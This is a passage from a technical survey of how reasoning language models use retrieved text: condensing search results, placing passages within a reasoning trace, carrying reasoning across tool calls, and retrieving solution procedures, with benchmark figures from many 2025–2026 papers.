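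Both groups also reward the notes during training for pointing to the right answer. Shi and colleagues give a small reward when the final answer is wrong but the notes contain the correct one. Dai and colleagues use a small model to judge whether the last note logically implies the correct answer. Neither check compares the notes with the documents, so a note with the right answer scores the same whether the model took that answer from a document or from memory.

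**Delegating to a browsing process.** *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Search-o1 by letting the separate process browse the web. The main model writes a query, then the same model, with a different instruction and its own trace, reads the results, searches again and follows links until it has enough information. Only its concise report enters the main trace. Removing this browsing process lowered average accuracy on four tests from 45.4% to 38.3%, while removing only the ability to click links lowered it to 42.6%.

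Later systems differ in which model condenses the documents and what it returns. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a browsing agent reads a page in segments and returns notes listed by web address. *RE-TRAC* (2026) has a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, summarise the text of PDF files. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) has the main model summarise each page in at most five sentences, which must cover the page's overall content and anything that helps with the current goal.

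*Search More, Think Less* (2026) and *G-ReAct* (2026) use nearly identical formats. For each page, the model returns an explanation of why the material is relevant, excerpts kept as close as possible to the original wording, and a summary. This uses more tokens than a summary alone. But if the main model receives the excerpts, it can check the summary against them, which is impossible in Search-o1.

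### What refinement can get wrong

Every search in Search-o1 needs an extra generation, in which the model rereads its trace, reads the pages and writes an analysis that the program discards. Li and colleagues do not report how long this takes. On GPQA, they measured a gain of two percentage points, or four questions out of 198, over a version that inserts search snippets and chosen pages unrefined.

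Their published examples also contain refinement errors. In the carbon question, only the first of the four sentences in the note on Grignard reagents answers the model's query. In the other three, the refiner goes on to the rest of the question. It attributes the second product to protonation, when the step is an oxidation, and reaches the wrong total of ten by "assuming no carbon is added or removed" in the remaining steps, which is what the model had to work out. The refiner went beyond the query because it was given the full question and told to continue the reasoning.

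The trace can contaminate a note in another way. When the model searched a second time for the city where Echosmith formed, the note referred to earlier confusion between Chino and Buffalo. Nobody had suggested Buffalo for Echosmith; it was the home of the other band in the question, and the refiner had apparently picked it up from the trace. The same note cited "multiple recent sources" without naming any, so the main model could not weigh them against the first note's source.

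The best measurements of such errors come from deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and pass condensed findings to one another until one writes a cited report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and used GPT-5 mini to check each sentence against the material the agent had received. A sentence failed if that material did not fully support it or if the agent had lost or omitted its citations. For copied excerpts, they checked whether the source supported the whole excerpt.

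| System | What the component condenses | Output | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | one page | summary | 0.9% |
| AI-Q | one page | copied excerpt | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | one page | copied excerpt | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | one page | summary | 14.9% |
| AI-Q | all pages from one query | summary | 62.0% |
| MS-Agent | findings from several searches | notes | 46.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | findings from several searches | notes | 50.0% |
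| AI-Q | findings from several searches | notes | 70.8% |

Condensing one page was fairly safe, but merging several was not. Most of the mistakes in the notes were unsupported content rather than citation errors. Unsupported content accounted for 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes (56% of all sampled sentences) and 92% in MS-Agent's (43% of all sampled sentences). The label is strict, though, because it includes sentences that the sources partly support.

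The comparison between one page and many is not controlled, because the systems use different models. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent both summarise single pages, but TrajectoryKit does so with the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and makes mistakes over ten times as often. The automatic judge is also imperfect: it matched the human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

Search-o1's refiner reads ten pages at once, so it resembles AI-Q's multi-page summariser more than the single-page ones. The 62% figure does not apply directly to Search-o1, which writes short notes without citations, but the result is still a reason to refine pages one at a time.

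Few of these early mistakes seem to cause errors in the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced AI-Q's faulty report sentences backwards and attributed 84.7% to the agent that writes the report and only 0.4% to the multi-page summariser. But the tracing stops at the first faulty agent it finds, so if the last agent drops a citation from a sentence that was already false, it misses the earlier mistake. Some bad summaries also do no harm because agents do not use everything they receive.

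Later agents do not always catch invented claims. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues describe, a searching agent invented a claim and the next two agents passed it on faithfully. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) likewise identifies the spread of early hallucinations as a main cause of failure in the six agents it covers. Agents are more likely to invent claims when evidence is thin. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* uses the term "synthesis hallucination" for content that an agent writes when its sources are insufficient. Search-o1's fixed sentence for an empty result is a partial safeguard because it gives the refiner an alternative to making something up.

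### What to log

To find a refinement error later, a developer needs the query, the page addresses, the page text as the system fetched it, the refiner's full output and the note added to the trace. Search-o1 already produces all of these, and saving the analysis it discards would only require more storage. Saving the page text matters because pages change or move behind paywalls. Hirsch and colleagues took their source documents from the systems' logs for this reason, and used the same logs to remove web addresses an agent had made up.

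The format of the note determines how much a program can check. If the note contains excerpts, the program can search for each one in the saved page. But the prompts in *Search More, Think Less* and *G-ReAct* allow small edits to excerpts, so requiring an exact match would reject some faithful ones. *MARDoc* (2026), a system for questions about long documents, links every reasoning step in its memory to the evidence it depends on, so when an answer is wrong, a checking agent can tell whether the evidence or the logic was at fault. In contrast, the prompt in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) has the model merge new findings into its existing notes without marking which parts are new. Tracing a sentence in the final notes to the reading that produced it would require a log of each intermediate version.

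A log helps only after the model has finished. To give the main model the source text while it is still working, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that reach AI-Q's report writer with excerpts from the pages those notes cited. Across 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the reports' quality score barely changed. The standard errors are about four points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

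Excerpts have their own weakness, as the 3.8% and 6.4% failure rates show. An excerpt can match the page word for word and still mislead because it leaves out a condition stated in the previous sentence. A string match cannot detect this, so the program has to give a model the whole page and ask whether the page supports the excerpt when read on its own, which adds another generation.

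## Where the retrieved text goes and how it is marked

A program can put the same 40-token note in the prompt, at the start of the trace, between two steps partway through, or after a finished draft of the reasoning. It can also send the note as a separate message outside the trace, so that the model thinks before and after reading it. Standard RAG puts the note in the prompt, and Search-o1 puts it in the middle of the trace. Anthropic and DeepSeek use the separate message in their commercial interfaces.

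### The same passages in the prompt and in the trace

In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (July 2025) tested the effect of changing only the position of the retrieved passages. They searched Wikipedia once per question with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The baseline put the best passages in the prompt, while their method, Passage Injection, put the same passages inside the thinking section, between the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. They thought a model that has learned to catch mistakes in its own reasoning would check the passages more critically if they were part of that reasoning.

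They ran three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba, and a distilled model, which had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and ComplexWebQuestions) and from PopQA, whose questions need only one fact. With five passages, the average F1 scores were:

| Model | No passages | Passages in prompt | Passages in prompt, instruction in trace | Passages and instruction in trace |
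|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.39 | 32.45 | 38.60 | 40.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.85 | 36.29 | 40.19 | 41.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.45 | 40.56 | 39.77 | 43.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.17 | 42.63 | 43.55 | 43.84 |

Passage Injection had the highest average score for every model, but its lead over putting the passages in the prompt was 7.9 points for Qwen3-8B and only 1.2 for the distilled model. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model that learned by imitation is less able to correct its own reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the distilled model had less to gain, because it already used passages in the prompt better than the other three. Across the four models, the better the score with passages in the prompt, the smaller the gain from moving them.

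Putting passages in the prompt could lower the smallest model's score. On ComplexWebQuestions, Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 without passages, 31.7 with passages in the prompt and 40.0 with passages in the trace. Moving the passages from the prompt to the trace generally helped more on multi-hop questions than on PopQA, where it added 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 for Qwen3-32B.

Moving passages into the trace also means adding an instruction there on how to use them. The fourth column of the table shows the effect of moving only the instruction. The instruction alone accounts for more than three quarters of the gain for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the distilled model. It did not help Qwen3-32B, where the whole gain depended on moving the passages. A developer who cannot put documents in the trace may therefore get much of the benefit from a short instruction there.

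To find the source of the gains, Tang and colleagues then controlled the quality of the passages. They gave the models either three random passages or passages in which a wrong name of the same type replaced the correct answer. Passage Injection scored higher than putting the passages in the prompt in almost all of these tests, with a larger difference for false passages than for random ones. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated the error when the passage was in the prompt and corrected it when the passage was in the reasoning trace.

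Models score better on the test with false passages if they rely on their memory instead of the retrieved text. This is risky, because a system retrieves documents for cases where the model's memory may be wrong. But a third test, in which every passage was good, suggests that Passage Injection does not simply make models ignore the text. The larger models scored about the same with either placement, and Qwen3-8B did better with the passages in its reasoning trace. For the larger models, the gain seems to come from being misled less by bad passages, not from making better use of good ones.

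The traces in these experiments were short. On ComplexWebQuestions, Qwen3-32B wrote 2,267 characters per question with passages in the prompt and 1,199 with passages in the trace. At about four characters per token, that is a few hundred tokens, compared with 12,000 or more in a long reasoning trace. In a trace that long, text inserted at the start would be almost as far from the final steps as text in the prompt.

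### Losing track of the prompt

Distance may matter because of attention, the mechanism by which a model weights all earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights add up to one, so any weight on reasoning tokens leaves less for the passages. Tang and colleagues cite Tong Wu and others (2025), who observed that during reasoning a model attends mostly to the tokens it has just generated and less to its input. Tang and colleagues did not measure attention themselves, so this is only a likely explanation of their results.

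*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reasoning weakens a model's use of its prompt. The prompt contained a long list of numbers (keys), each paired with a random string (its value). In one task, the prompt named the key and the model had to return its value. In the other, the model first had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the key.

They also ran a version of the second task that removed most of the difficulty. They took cases in which the model had solved the problem correctly, stopped it when it began to look up the value, and inserted the correct key and the exact start of the entry. The model only had to copy the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct values for two of the models:

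| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | After reasoning, with key and start of entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,000–32,000 | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64,000–128,000 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 4,000–32,000 | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 64,000–128,000 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

With shorter prompts, Llama-3.1-8B found the value 80.6% of the time when asked directly, but only 40.7% of the time after reasoning, even when given the key and the start of the entry. In one published example, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out the key, 2880, listed more than 250 keys from memory and then invented a value. It wrote the same invented value when the experimenters supplied the start of the entry.

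Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the main problem is copying, since the models fail even when they can identify what to look for. They suspect that the model's own reasoning acts as a distractor. The reasoning need not be long. Qwen3-8B wrote only about 390 more tokens than in direct lookup, yet its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The test is harsh because one wrong character in a random string counts as a failure, and all the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model that has to recall that cinnamaldehyde has nine carbons has an easier task.

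Their remedy is to have the model copy the evidence into its trace when it needs it. RecaLLM models write a special token that opens a "recall span" and another that closes it. Inside the span, the program allows only tokens that continue an exact match with earlier text. If $c$ is all the text so far and $r_{1:k}$ are the $k$ tokens already copied, the allowed next tokens are

$$\mathcal{A}(c, r_{1:k}) = \{\, v : c_{i:i+k-1} = r_{1:k} \text{ and } c_{i+k} = v \text{ for some position } i \,\},$$

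together with the token that closes the span. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero. If the text contains "2880," only once, a model that has copied those characters can continue only with the value that follows them. However, $c$ includes the model's own trace as well as the prompt, so a value that the model invented earlier also counts as a legal copy. The method guarantees that a span is exact, but not that it is relevant or true.

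After training on prompts of at most 10,000 tokens, the RecaLLM version of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on lookup after reasoning from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. When Whitecross and Rahimi removed the restriction on tokens, average accuracy on this task fell from 92.8% to 72.1%. But scores rose from 62.2 to 70.2 on multi-hop questions and from 63.4 to 69.5 on single-fact questions. Exact copying seems to suit identifiers, numbers and formulas, while ordinary factual questions benefit from the freedom to paraphrase.

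Inserting a search result at the step that needs it has a similar advantage, because the text starts out next to the reasoning that uses it. But the trace keeps growing, so the model may have to copy an early result again later.

### Early, middle or late in the trace

In the first published comparison here of positions within a trace, He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SenTSR-Bench*, worked with time-series data such as machine sensor readings and server metrics. The inserted text did not come from a search. ChatTS-14B, a smaller model that specialises in time series, wrote it after examining the data, and a general reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used it to answer questions. They tried three positions:

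- **Early:** the specialist's observations go at the very start of the trace, before any of the general model's reasoning.
- **Middle:** the general model drafts its reasoning and rates its confidence in each sentence. The specialist checks the least confident sentence, and the general model resumes from that point with the feedback.
- **Late:** the specialist reviews the whole draft, and the general model revises its conclusion.

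The overall scores, as percentages, depended slightly on whether Claude received the data as text or as a chart:

| Insertion | Data as text | Data as chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| Middle | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Late | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Early | 71.5 | 73.6 |

All three positions helped, and early insertion was best overall, by 0.5 points on text and 1.5 on charts. But late insertion was best on questions that required the model to check a condition against the data, scoring about two to four points higher than early insertion.

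He et al. attribute the result to the specialist's weaknesses. Middle and late insertion require it to read and criticise a long trace, which it was not trained to do, and it tends to drift or make things up. A search engine only receives a query, so this reason for preferring early insertion does not apply to retrieval. Early insertion of retrieved text also has the same weakness as standard RAG, because it happens before the reasoning has revealed which fact the model lacks.

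The experiment also did not place text in Claude's real trace, because Claude 3.7 does not let outsiders write there. He et al. instead put the text in thinking tags in the prompt and told the model to continue from it. They report that this method reliably steers the model's reasoning, but their comparison of positions is only between three prompts that imitate a trace.

They also compared putting the specialist's analysis in the trace with putting it in an ordinary prompt, this time including open-weight models whose traces they could edit directly. The trace worked better on all three of their benchmarks. However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The prompt introduced the analysis as the work of another model that "may be limited in general reasoning", while the trace presented it as the model's own earlier thinking. Some of the gain could come from leaving out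 that warning.

### Markers, cues and cached computation

Markers around inserted text show the model where outside material begins and ends. They can be ordinary text tags, which a model can learn from an example in its prompt, or single tokens added to its vocabulary. A program can detect a single token more easily, but the model must be trained to use it. Whitecross and Rahimi trained only the new tokens' representations for five passes over their examples, then briefly adjusted the whole model. With either kind of marker, the program should remove any copies from retrieved pages, because a copied closing marker could make the insertion appear to end early.

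A continuation cue is a short phrase that leads the model back into its own reasoning. In early insertion, He and colleagues put it after the inserted text: "Wait, let me reflect on my previous thinking process with the time-series data." In middle insertion, it comes before the feedback and repeats the doubtful sentence, with a statement that the model is uncertain about it. The advantage of putting the cue after the text is that the last words the model reads resemble its own reasoning, not a web page. No experiment described here isolates the effect of the cue. The closest is the instruction-only run in Passage Injection, which shows that a short instruction in the trace can have a large effect.

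The insertion should also fall between steps, as in REALM-Retrieve. Inserting text as soon as a step ends keeps all the earlier reasoning. Middle insertion in SenTSR-Bench instead goes back to a doubtful sentence and discards everything after it. This prevents later steps from relying on the doubtful claim, but the model has to write that part of the trace again.

Position also determines how much stored computation the system can reuse, because the results for each token stay valid only while nothing before that token changes. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the trace has 10,000 and the system inserts a 40-token note. If the note goes at the end of the trace, the model processes only those 40 tokens, but if it goes at the end of the prompt, the model must also reprocess the whole trace, for a total of 10,040 tokens. Deleting an old note also forces the model to reprocess everything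 after it.

### Sending the reasoning back with the result

Developers who use closed models usually cannot insert text into the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the interface returns Claude's reasoning only as "thinking blocks", which contain an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and either a summary or no readable text. Developers must send these blocks back unmodified, and Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests in which the developer has written the beginning of the model's reply. Search results therefore go in a separate message between two stretches of thought.

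The loop is otherwise the same as in Search-o1, but the developer's program sends back the whole conversation, including the thinking, the search request and the result. Models that support interleaved thinking can then reason about each result before the next action. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the model calculates revenue of $7,500, thinks, looks up the monthly average of $5,200 and thinks again before comparing the two. Without interleaved thinking, it thinks only once, before it has seen either number.

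Anthropic tested such a pause with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by giving the model a "think" tool that it could call between actions. On simulated airline customer service, the share of tasks completed rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the tool came with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason, so the gain reflects better instructions as well as the extra thinking. On the easier retail tasks, the share rose from 78.3% to 81.2% without such a prompt. Anthropic now recommends its built-in thinking over this tool in most cases.

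When the model resumes reasoning after a search, its input contains only what the program sends or the provider has stored, so the earlier reasoning has to be included with the search result. Otherwise, the input contains the question, a query and a result, but not the plan that led to the query. In the carbon question, it would include the fact that cinnamaldehyde has nine carbons, but not the model's notes on which reactions add a carbon. The model could work those out again, but that uses more tokens and may produce a different answer.

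Providers handle missing reasoning differently. With Anthropic, a program must return every thinking block from the current exchange in the original order. If it switches thinking off partway through, the interface disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires all later requests to include the reasoning from any exchange that used a tool, and the interface returns an error if that reasoning is missing. DeepSeek ignores old reasoning from exchanges that did not use a tool.

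The largest set of measurements comes from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, which tested its M2 model with earlier reasoning kept and dropped:

| Benchmark | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
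| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 |

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports a similarly small gain on software bugs, about 3% on SWE-bench. This is probably because much of a coding agent's progress is saved in the edited files, whereas a search agent's record of ruled-out leads exists mainly in its reasoning. That would fit the 12.6-point loss on BrowseComp. MiniMax built M2 to carry its reasoning forward between tool calls, so models that rely less on earlier reasoning may lose less without it.

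Some programs drop reasoning by accident. MiniMax attributes many failures with M2 to the widely used Chat Completions interface, which originated at OpenAI and has no standard way to send reasoning back. Providers have added their own fields for it, such as DeepSeek's "reasoning_content" and MiniMax's "reasoning_details", so a program written for one provider can lose the reasoning when a developer switches to another.

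Editing the history can also make the model lose its reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each thinking block is tied to the text before it. If a program changes an earlier message, the blocks after the change fail a check, and Anthropic may reject the request. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the Responses interface drops the reasoning after such edits, which can lower answer quality and make the model use tokens repeating earlier work. A system that sends ten full pages and later replaces them with a short note therefore risks losing the reasoning that followed, so it is safer to condense the pages before the model first sees them.

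## Retrieving solution procedures instead of documents

So far the retrieved text has mostly supplied facts. On a hard problem, a model can have every fact it needs and still fail to work out how to use them. In Li and colleagues' problem about $\tan 2023x$, the search returned the right formula, but the model did not try applying it twice, so it guessed the answer from a pattern.

Wu and colleagues argue in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* that models working on mathematics, science and coding problems often lack procedural knowledge, which includes how to reframe a problem, choose an approach, check a step and back out of a dead end. Their system, Reasoning Memory, searches a store of short procedures taken from earlier reasoning traces.

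### Facts against methods

A pilot study compared three instruction-tuned models, which answer requests without long reasoning, with reasoning models from the same families. Every model received three passages retrieved from CompactDS, a general collection of 1.85 billion passages, using the question as the query. On AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the instruction-tuned models' scores rose modestly, while the reasoning models' scores rose little or fell. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 46.1% to 35.6% on AIME and from 42.7% to 31.9% on GPQA.

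The passages may simply have been poor. To check, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a paragraph of 100 to 200 tokens for each test problem, without the answer or any intermediate calculation. One version gave relevant facts and the other a general procedure. The table shows the average gain over the three tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Facts | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 9.7 | 11.4 |
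| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Both the procedures and the facts helped every model on average, so retrieved text does not inherently harm reasoning models. Procedures did better than facts, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points. On AIME, where methods should matter most, procedures beat facts for only three of the six models, and both lowered QwQ's score. GPT-5.2 also wrote each procedure after reading the problem, and a model that strong may reveal part of the solution just by choosing the right plan, an advantage that a procedure retrieved from a store does not have.

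### How Reasoning Memory works

The store comes from Nemotron, a public corpus from Nvidia with traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues kept one trace for each of about 3.2 million questions. QwQ-32B split each trace into about ten general subquestions, then wrote a procedure of about 200 tokens for each one. The result is 32 million pairs. When a new problem arrives:

1. The system opens the model's thinking with a sentence about searching for "a similar basic problem" that could unblock the current step.
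2. The model continues the text, and its next sentence becomes the query.
3. A retriever compares the query with the stored subquestions, not with the procedures, and returns the closest pairs.
4. The system inserts one pair into the thinking as a hint, adds "Okay," and lets the model continue.
5. It repeats step 4 with each of the other hints, so every hint gets its own group of traces.
6. It selects among the finished traces by length.

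One AIME 2025 problem asks for all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The model's query concerned converting 17 from base $b$, and the hint explained base conversion. The model then wrote 17 as $b+7$. The other number is $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, so $b+7$ must divide 56, which gives $b = 21$ and $b = 49$. The hint covers only the conversion, which such a model probably already knows, and not the subtraction that solves the problem.

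The system retrieves only at the start. *MILES*, which shares its name with *MILES* (2026) but has a different design, matches stored pairs of sub-goals and instructions to the current reasoning step.

Selection relies on the idea that an uncertain model branches and backtracks, which makes its trace longer. Each trace of length $\ell$ gets the score

$$\tilde r = \frac{\ell_{\max} - \ell}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

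where $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest lengths for that problem. The system drops any hint whose traces average 0.1 or less, then keeps the shortest remaining traces.

Suppose three hints each produce two traces. The first hint's traces are 4,000 and 6,000 tokens long, the second's are 5,000 and 11,000, and the third's are 11,500 and 12,000. The hints' average scores are 0.875, 0.5 and 0.03, so the system drops the third hint's traces and keeps the other four. A trace that reaches the 32,768-token limit without an answer gets the lowest score, so the rule also tends to remove unfinished traces.

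### Results against equal sampling

Sampling many traces and keeping the short ones can raise accuracy without any retrieval, so the right baseline uses the same sampling budget and length rule with no hints. The table shows average accuracy over six tests, including two AIME exams and two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The last two columns report the average accuracy of the eight traces that the system keeps out of 30 per problem.

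| Model | No retrieval | Equal sampling | Reasoning Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 45.4 | 54.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 65.0 | 69.6 |

Reasoning Memory gained 9.8 points over no retrieval across the three models, and equal sampling alone accounts for half of that gain. Wu and colleagues report relative gains of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over equal sampling.

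They also ran the comparison with eight traces per problem. Over both budgets, Reasoning Memory beat equal sampling in 34 of 36 comparisons. Both losses were with Qwen3-32B on GPQA, where Reasoning Memory scored 67.4% against 69.9% with eight traces and 68.1% against 68.2% with 30. The comparisons are not independent, because the same problems recur across models and budgets.

For the Llama model, the gain depends on choosing the hints by length. Wu and colleagues tried four other ways of choosing them, including the model's own rating of each hint's relevance, and still kept the shortest traces at the end. These methods averaged between 41.2% and 43.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and the older LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 44.9% for the length rule and 42.6% for equal sampling without hints.

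### Documents that hurt and documents that helped

The full experiment included two kinds of document retrieval, and their results for Qwen3-32B differ sharply:

| Text in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.6 |
| Three CompactDS passages | 60.4 | 38.8 |
| Ten Google results | 79.5 | 76.7 |

With eight traces per problem, Reasoning Memory also scored 76.7% on AIME 2025. Ordinary web pages therefore matched the procedures in that case.

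Leaked answers are one possible explanation. Wu and colleagues found that unrestricted Google results often contained the answer, so they allowed only pages dated up to the end of 2023, before either exam took place. This filter can still let through pages that their owners updated after that. But leaked answers should also have helped the two smaller models, which gained only 0.1 and 3.0 points on AIME 2025.

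Google may also have found better pages. The comparison changes the collection, the search method and the number of documents at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Chance matters too, because an 18-point gain on a 30-problem exam is only five or six problems.

CompactDS does not always hurt accuracy. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* that CompactDS passages raised the AIME scores of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Flash by 1.6 to 5.0 points. They used a different retriever and newer models than the pilot study.

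### Content or planning style

The stored procedures all describe an orderly plan in the first person, and Wu and colleagues accept that this style may help apart from the useful content. Wording alone can have a large effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 by fixing the first two tokens of its response, the second of which was "Okay". But Olmo-3-7B was a base model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. That training makes such openings more likely, so a reasoning model has less to gain from them.

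The empty-context control tests whether the opening sentence does the work. The model still writes a query, but the system inserts no procedure. All the runs below used 30 traces:

| Model and test | Equal sampling | Empty context | Majority vote | Reasoning Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B, AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, GPQA | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
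| Llama-8B distilled model, AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama-8B distilled model, GPQA | 44.7 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 46.1 |

The procedure added 21 points for OpenThinker3-7B on AIME. It added only one or two for the Llama model, and a majority vote over the answers did better on GPQA.

Testing whether the retrieved procedure has to be the right one would require a control with an irrelevant procedure in the same style, rather than an empty context. One of the paper's success stories is close to such a control. The problem is to find the total number of students in a school, given the number who take music and that they make up two thirds of the school. The retrieved subquestion was how to divide 3.6 by 1.6. The model solved the problem by setting up an equation, a step that wasn't in the hint.

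Other evidence suggests that a planning style is not enough. Wu and colleagues took general problem-solving templates from two libraries, one of 420 and one of 39, and inserted them in the same place in the trace. Both libraries lowered the average score of all three models compared with no retrieval.

*Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an irrelevant-text control in a related setting. The model was told to keep each reasoning step to five words and was given memories of solved problems in its prompt. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 43.0% without memories, 50.2% with randomly chosen ones and 56.2% with the best retriever, so more than half of the gain did not require a relevant memory. Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning, since in the paper's main MATH experiment the model wrote 460 tokens with memories and 100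 without.

### Overlap and small tests

The stored traces cover the same subjects as the tests. Nvidia removed test problems from Nemotron, but a store of 32 million entries can still contain very similar problems. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the gains depend on how similar the retrieved entry is to the test problem.

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) found that memory raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points when the stored problem was nearly identical to the new one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, and had no effect below that threshold. They conclude that the model was finding an answer rather than learning a method. Their memory held at most 2,000 solved problems, and their models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. A store of 32 million pairs split by subquestion might transfer better, but it would also contain more near-duplicates.

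Two results from Reasoning Memory suggest that overlap is not the whole explanation. About 94% of the source questions come from Nemotron's science and technology subset, yet science had the smallest gain over no retrieval. With 30 traces per problem, it gained 5 points, compared with 12 in mathematics and 9 in coding. Procedures taken only from coding traces also helped more on AIME than those taken only from mathematics traces. Wu and colleagues suggest that habits such as case analysis and checking carry over between subjects.

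They also tried one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which had probably trained on a version of the same corpus. Reasoning Memory beat equal sampling on AIME by 70.8% to 69.2%, tied on code, and lost on GPQA by 53.4% to 54.8%. A model that has already learned the procedures seems to gain little from retrieving them.

Small tests make these results harder to judge. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and sampling each problem eight times does not add problems to the test. In Shekar and colleagues' first run, on 40 GPQA questions, one type of memory raised the score by 15 points. When they repeated the test with 98 questions, the gain shrank to one point.

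### Whole traces, excerpts or summaries

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a trade-off in what to store. A full record of an attempt is faithful but specific to one problem, while an abstract lesson applies more widely but leaves out details.

Giving a model whole reasoning traces can lower its accuracy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models complete DeepSeek-R1 traces for similar problems. One trace lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, the example used the digits 1 to 8 and sums of about 18, and the model wrongly reused that sum in a divisibility problem with the same digits. Their remedy was to have the model compare the two problems, write down what carries over, and then solve the new one without seeing the old trace. With this method and an extra round of revision,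 a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.0 points higher than it did with no examples. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents also tend to follow remembered solutions instead of checking whether they fit the current task.

Arabzadeh and colleagues compared several forms of the same 59,000 traces. They put the top three results in the prompt and tested on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026:

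| Stored form | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Whole trace | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 512-token excerpts | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step procedure | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Likely mistakes and checks | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Summary at three levels of detail | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Plain excerpts had the best average, so cutting the traces up mattered more than rewriting them. Rewriting did better on GPQA, where gains were smaller. All three rewritten versions of the corpus cost about $65 to produce, not counting the original traces.

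Gemini's large gains partly reflect an output limit of 16,000 tokens. On one published problem, all eight of its attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence. With the list of mistakes in the prompt, seven of eight reached the right answer. Retrieval was still useful, but it may have helped the model finish sooner rather than supplied a method it lacked.

Zhang and colleagues compared formats while also restricting how much the model writes. Their test used DeepSeek-V3.2 on AIME 2024 with one retrieved memory, except in the row with fixed examples:

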